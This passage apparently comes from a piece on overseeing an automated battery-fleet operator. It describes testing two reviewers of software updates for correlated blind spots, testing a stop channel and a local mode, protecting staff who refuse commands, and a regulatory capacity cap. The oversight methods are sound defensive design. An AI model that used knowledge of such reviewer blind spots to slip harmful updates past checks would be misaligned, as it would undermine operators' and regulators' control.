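Inspectors would also give the two reviewers the same 100 harmful software updates and compare their mistakes. If each reviewer missed 30 and their errors were independent, about nine updates would get past both. If 25 got past both, the reviewers would have a shared blind spot, and the company would need a reviewer with different data or methods.

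The grid operator would test the stop channel by halting one group while the company's main network was disconnected and checking that the batteries reduced their output gradually. The company would then run that group in local mode through a cold winter evening. A year later, someone outside the company would review the pay, shifts and promotions of staff who had refused commands. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also count how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of stops.

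If the company failed any of these tests, the regulator could limit it to 1.5 GW of batteries until it passed. Even a full swing from charging to discharging would then stay within the 3 GW reserve.
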